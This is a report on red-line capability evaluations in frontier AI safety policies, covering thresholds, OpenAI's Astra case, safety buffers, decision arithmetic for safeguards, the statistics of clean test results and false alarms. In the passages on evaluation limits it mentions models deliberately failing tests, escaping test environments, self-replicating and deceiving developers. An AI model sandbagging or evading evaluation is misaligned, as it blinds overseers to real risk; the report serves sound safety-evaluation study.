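# Red-line capability evaluations: how thresholds trigger safety responses, and how results mislead

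## What a red-line evaluation is and what it is meant to trigger

A red-line capability evaluation tests whether an AI model has an ability so dangerous that its developer has promised, or is legally required, to respond with stronger protections. In August 2026, OpenAI tested an unreleased model called Astra and announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability. It therefore paused any work on the model that did not meet stricter security rules. On 1 September, it reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did have this ability, and two days later it released Astra with the added protections described in its *Safety overview* (2026).

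Companies publish their promises under various titles, such as responsible scaling policy, preparedness framework and frontier safety framework ("frontier" means the most capable models of the day). The wording varies considerably, but most of these documents share a chain of reasoning, which Astra's case illustrates.

### From a feared harm to a response

A red-line evaluation starts with a harm to be prevented. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harms, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. In cybersecurity, the company fears that a lone actor with a model able to break into any software could attack military or industrial systems, or OpenAI itself.

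The developer starts with a harm and works back to the ability an AI would need to contribute to it. A threat model connects the two by describing who would do what, and with which help from the AI. The capability threshold describes the required ability in words. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. It defines them as the minimal set of capabilities a model must have to cause the harm, in a passage quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a non-profit that tests AI models. A model meets OpenAI's critical threshold for hacking if it can do either of two things. The first is to find previously unknown flaws ("zero-days") in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human intervention. The second is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when a person supplies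 only the general aim.

Testers can't safely check this on a real power grid, so they use a proxy task, a safe and measurable substitute. One of OpenAI's was ExploitBench, in which a model has to turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks. Astra scored 100%. Because Astra might have seen the answers during training, OpenAI built a new set from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did far better on it than the company's previous model. But 20 flaws in one piece of software are far fewer than the threshold's "many" critical systems would involve, so experts also tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It discovered new flaws in them and chained these into complete break-ins, which is much closer to what the threshold describes.

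For automated tests like the benchmarks, developers can set an indicative threshold in advance, a score they will treat as a sign that the model may have reached the capability threshold. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, chose an unusually simple one: 50% accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. If a model scores higher, Magic must put a full set of dangerous-capability tests in place before much further development, and only those tests can trigger safeguards. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, uses a comparison instead of a fixed score. If its model does worse on public benchmarks than another company's model that evaluators have found to be definitely below the threshold, G42 presumes that its own is below too.

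Proxy tasks are much better at showing that a model is below a threshold than that it has reached one. If any model with the dangerous ability would succeed at the proxy task, then failure is evidence that the ability is missing. Success leaves the matter open, since a model might manage the easier task and still fail at the real one. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties, likewise states that some tests can help rule a threshold out, but that passing them does not establish that the model has reached it. Even the inference from failure depends on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools, attempts and extra training that testers use to bring out what a model can do. OpenAI treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on ability.

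People make the final judgement, called the determination. At OpenAI, the test results go in a report to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body of company leaders. The group can find that the model is over the threshold, find that it is not, or ask for a "deep dive" such as expert attacks on the model, laboratory studies or outside evaluation. It weighs all the available evidence, including how good the tests were. OpenAI's leadership then accepts or rejects the group's recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

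The last step is the response, which may be refusal training, monitoring, limits on who may use the model, protection against theft, or a pause. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, object that this whole process measures the wrong thing, because an ability is a source of risk, and how much harm follows depends on attackers, targets and defences that no capability test covers. They add that phrases like "meaningful uplift" are too vague to enforce consistently. Their point about what the tests measure is fair. It is a weaker objection to using thresholds to decide when to start protecting a model, since that decision doesn't require an estimate of expected deaths. But it is a strong objection to basing the response itself on these tests, because a test of ability doesn't show a developer how much protection is enough.

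### If-then commitments, tripwires and limit evals

Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls the promise behind such a test an if-then commitment: if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or development if necessary to ensure this. This lets a company keep building while its models are harmless and still commit in advance to a burdensome step if they become dangerous. It doesn't require people to agree now on when a dangerous model will arrive.

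METR proposed the idea in 2023. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was the first to adopt it, on 19 September of that year. Anthropic now describes the original version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. OpenAI (2023) published the first version of its *Preparedness Framework* on 18 December, and Google DeepMind had its own policy by mid-2024. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write similar policies. The texts have all been revised since. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists six versions by April 2026, including a rewrite that Anthropic (2026) announced that February.

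Karnofsky calls the X in the formula a tripwire, and he notes that the companies published theirs without explaining how they chose them. He doesn't fault them for this, because a company that waited for thorough research might wait for years while its models improved. His paper proposes that a good tripwire needs a plausible threat model, and that the protections against the threat must be hard to put in place, since a developer can apply an easy fix when the danger appears. The threat must carry some real chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion. The ability should also be one that models might gain fairly soon, and its description must be concrete enough to guide the design of a test.

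He found the early frameworks weak on that last criterion. Their thresholds were loose and their tests were easy. Some tested, for instance, whether a model could answer questions about chemical and biological weapons, which is much easier than reliably coaching an amateur through making one. Easy tests were good enough while models failed them, but a developer with only easy tests can't tell whether a model that passes them is dangerous.

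Karnofsky proposes pairing each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could in principle run and use for a decision. His example is testing whether a model can guide an amateur all the way through a safe task as difficult as producing a weapon of mass destruction. This would be slow and expensive, and he does not expect developers to run it often. They can instead use cheaper tests built around any task they can show to be a prerequisite for the limit eval. If a model fails one of these tests, that is evidence that it would fail the limit eval too. A model that passes the limit eval may still lack the dangerous ability in messier real-world conditions, but no practical test remains that could show this. Karnofsky concludes that the developer should then assume a strong possibility of danger and act on it.

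### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI sets capability thresholds at two levels, High and Critical. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing danger. A model at the Critical level brings a meaningful risk of a new kind of danger. The 2025 version of its framework applies both levels to three areas.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering cycle for a threat without human intervention |
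| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or plans and executes novel attacks from a general aim |
| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, measured against 2024 | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |
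| General requirement | Safeguards before release, and security controls during development | Safeguards during development too, whether or not OpenAI plans a release |

At the High level, OpenAI requires only security controls for self-improvement, but for cybersecurity it also requires protection against the model's own unauthorised actions before large-scale use inside the company. The reason for requiring safeguards earlier at the Critical level is clearest in cybersecurity, where a model that can break into hardened systems may escape its test environment or be stolen long before any customer has access.

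The 2025 text was weakest on the Critical response. OpenAI wrote that in all three areas it would halt further development until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard, but it left that standard for later. One critic complained at the time, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, that the company had not yet figured out what it would do. Astra made OpenAI decide on a response. It delayed parts of the model's development and worked out stricter controls as it went, and it conceded in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed an approach broader than the current framework. By late September it was arguing, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that safety documentation should be required before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) continues. In November, *Managing frontier AI risk*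 set out OpenAI's safeguards separately for research, internal use and release.

OpenAI had also changed what a threshold triggers at the point of release. According to Fortune (2025), the company had said before April 2025 that it would release nothing that presented more than a "medium" risk. The later framework permits the release of a High or Critical model if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, so the decision now depends on the quality of the safeguards as much as on the test. OpenAI may also lower its requirements if a rival releases a model at the same level without comparable protection, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and OpenAI stays more protective than the rival.

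### What twelve company policies share

METR compared twelve company policies in December 2025 and counted how many contained each of nine elements. All twelve include safeguards on deployed models, some form of accountability and a procedure for updates. Eleven cover the security of model weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to run the model. Nine define capability thresholds, nine specify when or how often to test, and nine give conditions for halting deployment. Eight give conditions for halting development. Only seven state an intention to bring out a model's full capabilities during testing.

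METR's lists show that six policies contain all nine elements: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42. Magic and xAI define thresholds but state no intention to elicit full capability. METR singles out the same two companies for relying heavily on benchmark numbers, and a low score is less informative when a company hasn't committed to eliciting a model's full capability. The count covers only what companies wrote down, and a company may test more or less thoroughly than its policy promises. It also predates the 2026 rewriting of Anthropic's policy.

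The policies most often list biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research as dangers. Some also list others, such as a model that copies itself across servers and earns the money to keep itself running, or one that deceives its developers.

### Why the alarm should sound early

A red-line evaluation needs to trigger a response before a model reaches the dangerous capability level, because safeguards take weeks or months to build, developers test only occasionally, and users often find ways to get more out of a model than its testers did. The usual solution is a safety buffer, which is a gap between the capability level that triggers a response and the level that is dangerous.

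Simple arithmetic gives the size of the gap. Let *C* be the dangerous level, *g* the growth in ability per month, *T* the months between tests, *L* the months needed to build safeguards, and *e* the ability that better elicitation may later add. In the worst case a model scores just under the alarm level *A*, crosses it the next day, and goes unnoticed for *T* months, after which the safeguards take another *L*. For protection to be ready in time, the alarm has to satisfy

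*A* ≤ *C* − *g*(*T* + *L*) − *e*.

If, hypothetically, a developer tests every six months and needs three months to build safeguards, the alarm threshold should be at least nine months of progress below the dangerous capability level, plus a margin for abilities the tests fail to elicit. The weakest assumption here is that progress is steady, because a model's capabilities can jump from below the threshold to the dangerous level between two tests.

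Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which METR quotes, for example, required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute (roughly, training computation adjusted for better methods) or after six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. A commenter on *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy*, a post about an earlier stage of the policy, tentatively read its "yellow line" tests as sitting at least a sixfold step in effective compute below the "red line". If both figures applied together, a model that just missed the yellow line could grow fourfold before its next assessment and still be a factor of 1.5 short of the red one, which leaves little room for building anything. Anthropic also counted on the buffer to cover its own testing mistakes. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* reproduces a passage of the older policy in which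 the company expected that it usually would not have to withdraw a released model if testers had underestimated it.

Other companies set similar testing intervals. Microsoft commits to an assessment at least every six months. Naver, a Korean internet company, aims for one every three months, or sooner if performance rises sixfold.

OpenAI starts work on safeguards once a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal determination. It did so for biology in June 2025, when its models were approaching the High level. OpenAI had much less warning with Astra, because it reached its "cannot rule out" conclusion based on tests from the preceding few days. It then had to slow the model down while it caught up on safeguards. A buffer wide enough to finish safeguards before a model reaches the threshold avoids the need to pause, but it also produces more false alarms.

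### Two meanings of "red line"

In company policies, a red line sets a condition on development and release. Under Magic's policy, if the risk under one of its threat models passes a "red-line", the company adopts safety measures. It pauses development only in the worst case. Development and release may continue once the protections work.

Campaigners and diplomats often use "red line" in a stricter sense, to mean an act or a system that nobody may pursue at all. Jackson and colleagues trace this sense to the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines, which treat some risks as intolerable however well anyone manages them. They place the 2025 Global Call for AI Red Lines in the same tradition, as an international appeal for clear and verifiable limits on universally unacceptable risks. The European Union's AI Act has bans of this kind in its "unacceptable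 risk" category.

OpenAI could find Astra over a red line in the company sense and release it the same week without breaking its own rule, whereas a ban would have prohibited the release. The two senses coincide where a policy makes no provision for adequate safeguards. Meta, for example, commits to stopping development if a model would uniquely enable a catastrophe and the company cannot mitigate the risk. From here on, this report uses "red line" in the company sense.

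### What the law asks of thresholds

Legislators have mostly adopted the companies' idea of a safety framework and left its contents to the companies. California's Senate Bill 53, in the text that METR quotes, requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with a safety framework that describes the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The developer chooses those thresholds. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use. The bill sets the threshold for catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, much lower than in OpenAI's own framework. New York's RAISE Act, according to Jackson and colleagues' summary,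 requires large developers to set up and disclose safety frameworks for severe harms such as AI-assisted bioweapons, and to report critical safety incidents.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, written to accompany the AI Act, covers the design of thresholds in more detail. Companies that sign it agree to define measurable risk tiers based on what models can do, to use state-of-the-art elicitation, and to proceed with a model only if they find its risks acceptable. At least one tier must be a level that the model has not yet reached. OpenAI presents its *Frontier Governance Framework* as its response to both the Californian law and the European code. The framework's top tier for cyberattacks repeats the Critical threshold almost word for word. Astra has now met that threshold, so on a plain reading of the code, the framework needs a higher tier for cyberattacks.

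## The two errors a threshold can make, and what each costs

A developer that tests a model against a capability threshold can make two mistakes. It can clear a model that is over the threshold and release it without the safeguards it needs, or it can impose those safeguards on a model that doesn't need them. The first mistake could kill thousands of people. The second costs money, blocks legitimate users and may make people less likely to believe the next warning. If the developer lowers the score that triggers an alarm, it will miss fewer dangerous models but impose unneeded safeguards on more harmless ones.

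### When safeguards are worth their cost

Suppose that safeguards cost *C* and prevent a loss *L* if the model is over the threshold, and let *p* be the probability that it is over. A developer that does nothing faces an expected loss of *pL*. One that adds the safeguards pays *C* whether or not they turn out to matter. The safeguards are therefore worth having when *pL* is greater than *C*, which means when

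*p* > *C*/*L*.

If the loss is twenty times the cost of the safeguards, the line is at 5%. Doctors can use the same reasoning to decide whom to treat. According to *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, a doctor who treats everyone with at least a 5% risk of a disease is in effect judging an untreated case to be 19 times worse than an unnecessary treatment. (The figure is 19 and not 20 because leaving someone untreated at least saves the cost of the treatment.)

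The ratio of twenty is only an illustration, and changing it changes the answer. If the safeguards would prevent only half of the loss, the value of *p* that justifies them rises to 10%. The answer also depends on whose losses the developer counts. A company that would bear only a tenth of the damage would, if it considered only its own interests, wait until *p* reached 50%. A law that lets developers choose their own thresholds, as California's does, also leaves much of this judgement to them.

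### What a clean result is worth

The developer also needs an estimate of *p*. Suppose that before testing it puts the chance that its model is over the threshold at 20%, perhaps because the previous model came close. Its test catches 60% of models that are over and wrongly flags 10% of those that are not. For 100 such models, the average results would be:

| | Over the threshold | Not over | Total |
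|---|---|---|---|
| "Above" result | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| "Below" result | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Of the 80 models with a "below" result, 8 are over the threshold, so a "below" result reduces *p* from 20% to 10%. Of the 20 models with an "above" result, 12 are over, so *p* rises to 60%. Although a "below" result halves the probability, 10% is still twice the 5% line, so the developer should add the safeguards anyway. If the developer does nothing because the result was "below", it has been falsely reassured, even though the test performed exactly as expected.

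The developer would do better to safeguard all 100 models than to follow this test. Safeguarding all of them costs 100*C*. Safeguarding only the 20 flagged models costs 20*C*, but the 8 missed models add a loss of 20*C* each, for a total of 180*C*.

A second clean result can change the decision. The initial odds that the model is over the threshold are 1 to 4. A dangerous model gets a clean result 40% of the time and a harmless one 90%, so a clean result multiplies the odds by 0.4/0.9, which lowers them to 1 to 9. A second, independent clean result multiplies them by the same factor, which lowers them to about 1 to 20, or a probability of about 4.7%. That is just low enough for the developer to reasonably go without the safeguards.

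This works only if the two tests are independent. If both use the same weak prompting and so always give the same result, the second one changes nothing and *p* stays at 10%. A partial overlap is almost as bad, because to bring *p* below 5%, the second test has to catch more than 57% of the dangerous models that the first one missed, barely less than the 60% it catches in general. One developer's tests often share a team, tools and an idea of the threat, so the developer should be very cautious about combining their results as if they were independent.

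A better test helps more than a second mediocre one. If the developer adds safeguards whenever either test flags a model, the expected total is 96*C* per hundred models, only slightly less than the cost of protecting them all. A single test that catches 90% of dangerous models, and still flags 10% of harmless ones, would reduce *p* after a clean result to 2.7% and the expected total to 66*C*.

### Twenty failures in a row

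Some tests miss dangerous models because the model gets too few attempts. Suppose a model attempts a proxy task 20 times and never succeeds. A model with a true success rate of *q* fails *n* times in a row with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% for 20 attempts gives a *q* of about 14%. So 20 straight failures are compatible, at the usual 95% standard, with a model that succeeds about one time in seven.

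Medical researchers face the same problem when a drug trial records no side effects. For samples above 30, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends approximating the upper bound by dividing three by the number of patients. It also advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects before treating a zero as reassuring. For AI testers, 59 straight failures would lower the bound to 5%, and 299 would lower it to 1%.

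Low success rates matter because an attacker may try more often than the testers did. If the true rate is 5%, testers who make 20 attempts have a 36% chance of seeing no successes, while an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. A hacker who can test an exploit privately and discard the failures needs only one success. A low success rate offers more protection when each failure uses up scarce materials or might alert the police.

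The attempts also have to be independent. Twenty attempts may really be five attempts at each of four tasks. If the model gets the same result every time it attempts a given task, the testers have only four independent results, and the upper bound rises from 14% to 53%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives a standard correction for less extreme cases. The effective number of attempts is *n* divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *n* is the total number of attempts, *m* is the number in each group of similar attempts, and *ρ* is the correlation within a group. With groups of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the effective number of attempts is 29% of the total.

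Kaur found a case of this ambiguity in Anthropic's 2023 report on its Claude 2 model. The report said that 4 of 328 prompts had produced a harmful response. But the testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the report didn't state how many of those were harmful, so readers can't work out how often a single response would be harmful, which is what a user would want to know.

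### Whether tests can show more than a lower bound

Extra attempts can't fix a test that elicits the model's abilities poorly. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can establish what a model is able to do, but not what it is unable to do, because a failure may only reflect poor elicitation and no principled method exists for telling when elicitation is complete. They cite a hacking test on which GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 5% to 71% once other researchers gave it better tools. They add that a model might pick up a missing skill from material in its prompt, so even failure at every component of a dangerous task is weak evidence that the model can't do the whole task.

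Barnett and Thiergart allow one exception in principle, for misuse by people. Testers then need to find only what an attacker could get the model to do, not everything it can do. That may be feasible if the testers have advantages that attackers lack, such as a helpful-only model or the ability to fine-tune. Those advantages disappear if someone steals the model, and testers may be less skilled than a state's experts. Barnett and Thiergart thought that actual testing in 2024 fell well short of this standard. They see no such exception for a model that acts on its own, because it might use abilities that no tester knew how to draw out, or fail a test on purpose. They also doubt that developers can rely on a safety buffer, since the abilities they watch for as early warnings could appear at the same time as the dangerous ones.

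The claim that tests give only lower bounds is too strong if taken literally, because a clean result in the worked example halved the probability of danger. But the argument does give reason to doubt that anyone knows how often a dangerous model would succeed at the test. The 60% in the example was an assumption. If the true figure were 10%, the same as the rate of false alarms, a clean result would provide no information about whether the model is dangerous.

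One answer is to state such assumptions openly and defend each of them. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how a developer could do this for hacking. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable, and industries such as nuclear power and aviation have long used them. The paper's safety case is an "inability" argument, meaning that the model could not do the harm even without any safeguards.

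The template starts from the claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and breaks this into scenarios. In one, a person without technical expertise uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The developer then substitutes a claim it can test, that the model doesn't raise such a person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" on two sets of hacking puzzles. It must justify this substitution, for example by testing how well people of different skill levels do unaided, asking experts whether the puzzles predict real hacking, and documenting that the testers kept improving their prompts, tools and fine-tuning until the gains tailed off. The template also lists "defeaters", or ways a claim could fail. For example, outside groups may keep better elicitation methods secret, and a state may have private data on software flaws to train the model on. For both,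 Goemans and colleagues propose a threshold conservative enough that some later improvement would not make the model dangerous.

This shows critics which assumption to attack, though it doesn't refute Barnett and Thiergart. Its main weakness, as Goemans and colleagues acknowledge, is that it treats each claim as true once the developer has supported it. They suggest attaching probabilities in future, and the effect could be large. If an argument depends on five independent claims and each is 95% certain, the chance that they all hold is only 77%. A false claim would leave the conclusion unsupported, though it wouldn't make the model dangerous. A 23% chance of an unsupported conclusion is hard to ignore when the line for action is at 5%.

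Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, propose Bayesian networks for this kind of calculation. A Bayesian network links variables and assigns each a probability, which analysts can estimate from benchmarks, expert attacks and other evidence, and update as more arrives. Such a network could also provide a better-founded starting estimate than the assumed 20%. Many of its inputs would still depend on judgement, but outsiders could see and challenge them.

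### Which claims a clean result supports

Kaur answers the sceptics by calculating which claims a clean result supports, which depends largely on how rare the harmful output is. Suppose one model produces harmful output on 1% of prompts and another on 0.5%. If testers see none in 520 prompts, the size of a widely used public test set, the odds that they are testing the safer model rise by a factor of almost 14. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result raises the odds by a factor of only 1.3. If they are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 200,000, even 100,000 clean prompts would not double the odds. Kaur concludes that for harms this rare, developers should stop enlarging their benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

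These figures measure how often a model produces harmful output, which depends partly on how often it refuses. To judge ability, a developer needs to know how often its procedure succeeds with a model that has the ability, and how often it appears to succeed with a model that lacks it. Kaur proposes measuring the first rate with a positive control, a reference model known to have the ability. The measured rate would replace the 60% assumed in the worked example. Kaur writes that developers often build suitable models, but almost none publish the result.

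A procedure that separates dangerous models from acceptable ones well can be very efficient. Kaur describes a hypothetical campaign by expert attackers that would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign is as informative as about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts for a harm that occurs once in a thousand. But the campaign counts as a single trial even if the experts send a hundred prompts, because each prompt builds on earlier responses.

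This is a good answer to the argument about lower bounds for abilities that some existing model already has. It helps much less with the first model to gain a new ability, because there may be no positive control yet. It also assumes that the new model responds to the test as the control did. If the new model realises it is being tested and deliberately does badly, a clean result would be weaker evidence than the calculation implies. Goemans and colleagues called that problem hypothetical in 2024, but Kaur, writing later, does not.

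Kaur also compares safety tests to surrogate endpoints in medicine. A surrogate endpoint is what a drug trial measures in place of the outcome patients care about, such as blood pressure in place of strokes. Blood pressure supports a conclusion about strokes only if it predicts them in the people who will take the drug. Similarly, a model's failure at hacking puzzles is reassuring only if performance on the puzzles predicts success in real attacks. Kaur points out that medical regulators once read too much into clean results, taking the absence of side effects in small trials as evidence of safety. After failures such as thalidomide, they kept relying on trials but required them to be larger and planned in advance.

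The comparison is a good guide to what developers should try to show, but showing it will be harder for them than for medical researchers, who can follow patients for years and count strokes. In cybersecurity, developers can at least compare test scores with real break-ins. For biological weapons, there is fortunately no series of AI-assisted attacks to check a proxy task against, so the best available substitute is a harder, more realistic test, like the limit eval Karnofsky proposed.

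### The chance of missing a crossing

So far the calculations have dealt with one model at a time. The safety-buffer formula covered a series of improving models, but it assumed that the first test after a crossing would detect it. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, drop that assumption. They place danger on a single scale and let *r*(*u*) be the sensitivity of the tests at each level *u*. If the threshold is at *T* and the model has reached a higher level *y*, only tests between *T* and *y* can reveal the crossing. Easier tests don't bear on it, and the model fails harder ones. The chance that every relevant test misses is

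exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), integrated from *T* to *y*.

In one of their illustrations, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is at 5 and the sensitivity is 0.5 throughout. When a model reaches level 10, the chance that the crossing is still undetected is exp(−2.5), or about 8%. If the sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6, because the developer has few tests for abilities that advanced, the chance of a miss rises to about 40%. If the threshold itself is in the thinly tested region, the chance is over 80%, and making the easier tests four times as sensitive does not reduce it.

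The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a developer with excellent tests up to the threshold and few beyond it can easily miss the crossing. Bova and colleagues also calculate that, with tests spread evenly across the whole scale, the weaker set detects a crossing after an average delay of 1.5 units of progress and the stronger set after 0.5.

They say they left false alarms out of their model to keep the mathematics manageable. In that model, an extra test can only help, but in practice each one is another chance to flag a harmless AI model. If a developer runs ten independent tests and each wrongly flags 10% of harmless models, a harmless model has a 65% chance of at least one "above" result.

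### What false alarms cost

In the worked example, a developer that protects all 100 models puts needless safeguards on 80 of them. This is still the right choice under the decision rule because the 20 dangerous models matter so much, but there is little evidence on how much of a burden the needless safeguards impose. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its protections against chemical and biological weapons had come at "reasonable costs to the operation of the company". That statement doesn't cover the burden on people outside the company, such as a biologist whose legitimate question a filter blocks, or a security team that can't use a model to find and repair flaws in its own software. Restricting the security team reduces safety as well as convenience, and a proper estimate of *C* should include that loss.

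A false alarm may also make people less likely to trust the developer's later warnings. Most research on this "cry-wolf effect" concerns storms and evacuations, and it is not settled. *Socio-meteorology* (2021), a study of flood warnings, describes the effect's existence as still debatable, but argues that the thresholds real weather services use make sense only if forecasters take it into account. *The Cry Wolf Effect in Evacuation* (2019) models an authority that receives vague signals of danger and orders evacuations on weak evidence, so that people stop complying. It mainly recommends investing in better detection. The wording of a warning may also help. Insurance Journal's *How 'Crying Wolf' in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reports research by LeClerc and Joslyn, who found that people were more likely to trust and follow bad-weather warnings that gave a probability.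 This suggests that a developer should publish "a 10% chance of being over the threshold" rather than "potentially dangerous".

These findings may not carry over to AI. People soon learn whether a forecast storm arrived, but if a developer adds safeguards and no attack follows, outsiders can't tell whether the safeguards worked or the model was harmless all along.

How many false alarms people should tolerate depends on what they stand to lose, which complicates the argument some make for simply tolerating more. *How much should the ideal person cry wolf*, an online essay, correctly calculates that if a wolf attack is a hundred times worse than responding to an alarm, stopping one attack is worth up to 99 false alarms. But a reader replied that the shepherd's neighbours may have less to lose. If an attack is only ten times worse for them than responding, they will reasonably stop coming long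 before the shepherd should stop calling. The same can happen with AI. At a 7% probability, a company that puts *L* at twenty times *C* should act, while a government that puts it at ten times *C* should not, even if they agree about the evidence.

This makes collective action harder. Anthropic had hoped that when a model reached a threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act as well, but its models approached thresholds without clearly passing them. Anthropic added the safeguards as a precaution, but found that its uncertainty made for "a weak external case" for action across the industry. A company can decide to protect its own model when there is a 10% chance that it has crossed a threshold, but persuading rivals to accept the same burden is much harder, especially since nine out of ten well-judged alarms at that level will be false.

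Fear of raising a false alarm can also keep people quiet about real dangers. In ten studies with 5,342 participants, including AI researchers and local policymakers, *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) found that people were reluctant to warn of unlikely but large-scale risks because they expected blame if nothing happened. Companies also have a financial reason to keep quiet. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) reports Anthropic's argument that its old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger very costly measures or even a pause. Attaching an excessive response to a threshold can therefore produce false reassurance.

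### The burden of proof in "cannot rule it out"

Some developers require safeguards unless the evidence shows that a model is below the threshold. OpenAI did so when it announced that it could not rule out critical hacking ability in Astra. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy similarly allowed a model to keep its ordinary safeguards only if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds.

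Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, describe a statistical version of this choice for uplift studies, which measure how much better people do a task with the model than without it. A developer can test whether the average estimate is below the threshold, or whether the upper end of the confidence interval is. The second test is much stricter. If the interval overlaps the threshold, they call for a larger study. The same choice arises with the 20 failed attempts. Suppose the indicative threshold is a 10% success rate. The model's observed rate is zero, which is below the threshold, but the upper bound is 14%, so the testers can't rule out a true rate above 10%. They would need 29 straight failures to do that, and even then they would have a bound only on the success rate for this task. The decision rule requires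 the probability that the model is over the capability threshold, which also depends on the starting estimate and on how well the task represents the real danger.

When the potential harm is much larger than the cost of safeguards, the decision rule puts the burden of proof on showing that the model is safe. If *L* is twenty times *C*, the developer must bring *p* below 5% before it can go without safeguards. If the safeguards cost almost as much as the harm they prevent, the developer would add them only when it was nearly certain that the model was dangerous.

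One objection is that this lets ignorance alone trigger a response. A developer that runs no tests stays at its starting estimate of 20% and has to add safeguards, though it has observed nothing dangerous. A bad test has the same effect. So does a saturated test, where models score too high for the results to distinguish safe from dangerous levels of ability. Anthropic ran into this problem in biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the results weren't strong evidence that the risk was high either.

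Defenders of the rule can reply that ignorance is a reason for caution when a mistake would be disastrous. *Risk and Scientific Reputation* (2022), an essay on the lessons of cold fusion, defends a related "high stakes/low bar" principle, on which even an improbable view deserves a serious hearing if enough depends on it. They can also argue that the developer is in the best position to test its model, so a rule that cleared untested models would reward it for not testing. And unlike a catastrophe, safeguards can be reversed when better evidence arrives.

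This reply is persuasive as long as there is some positive reason to think the model might be over the threshold. The starting estimate of 20% needs a basis, such as a previous model that came close. If a developer had good grounds to start at 2%, the estimate would already be below the 5% line and the model could go without the safeguards. No finite set of tests reduces the probability to zero, so a literal reading of "cannot rule it out" would require the safeguards for every model forever, and testing would have little point.

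Whether to act also depends on the cost of the response. If there is a 10% chance that the model is over the threshold, safeguards that cost a twentieth of the potential loss are worth having, because they are justified at any probability above 5%. A pause that costs a fifth of the loss is not, because it requires a probability above 20%. The same uncertainty can therefore justify filters and monitoring without justifying a halt. Anthropic warned that its costs might not stay reasonable at higher levels of capability. A 10% chance also doesn't justify announcing that the model is dangerous. The model is probably below the threshold, so reporting it as over would exaggerate the result.

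Better measurement would ease much of this difficulty. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities drawn up with more than 100 conference participants, lists quantitative risk assessment as a way to reduce the need for large safety margins. But Kaur's calculations imply that no feasible number of clean results could rule out very rare harms, so even the larger studies that Raman and colleagues recommend would be insufficient for them. In those cases, a developer that adds safeguards because it can't rule out danger should say at the time what other evidence would persuade it to remove them.

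## Benchmark scores against a threshold: the biology tests of GPT-6 Astra

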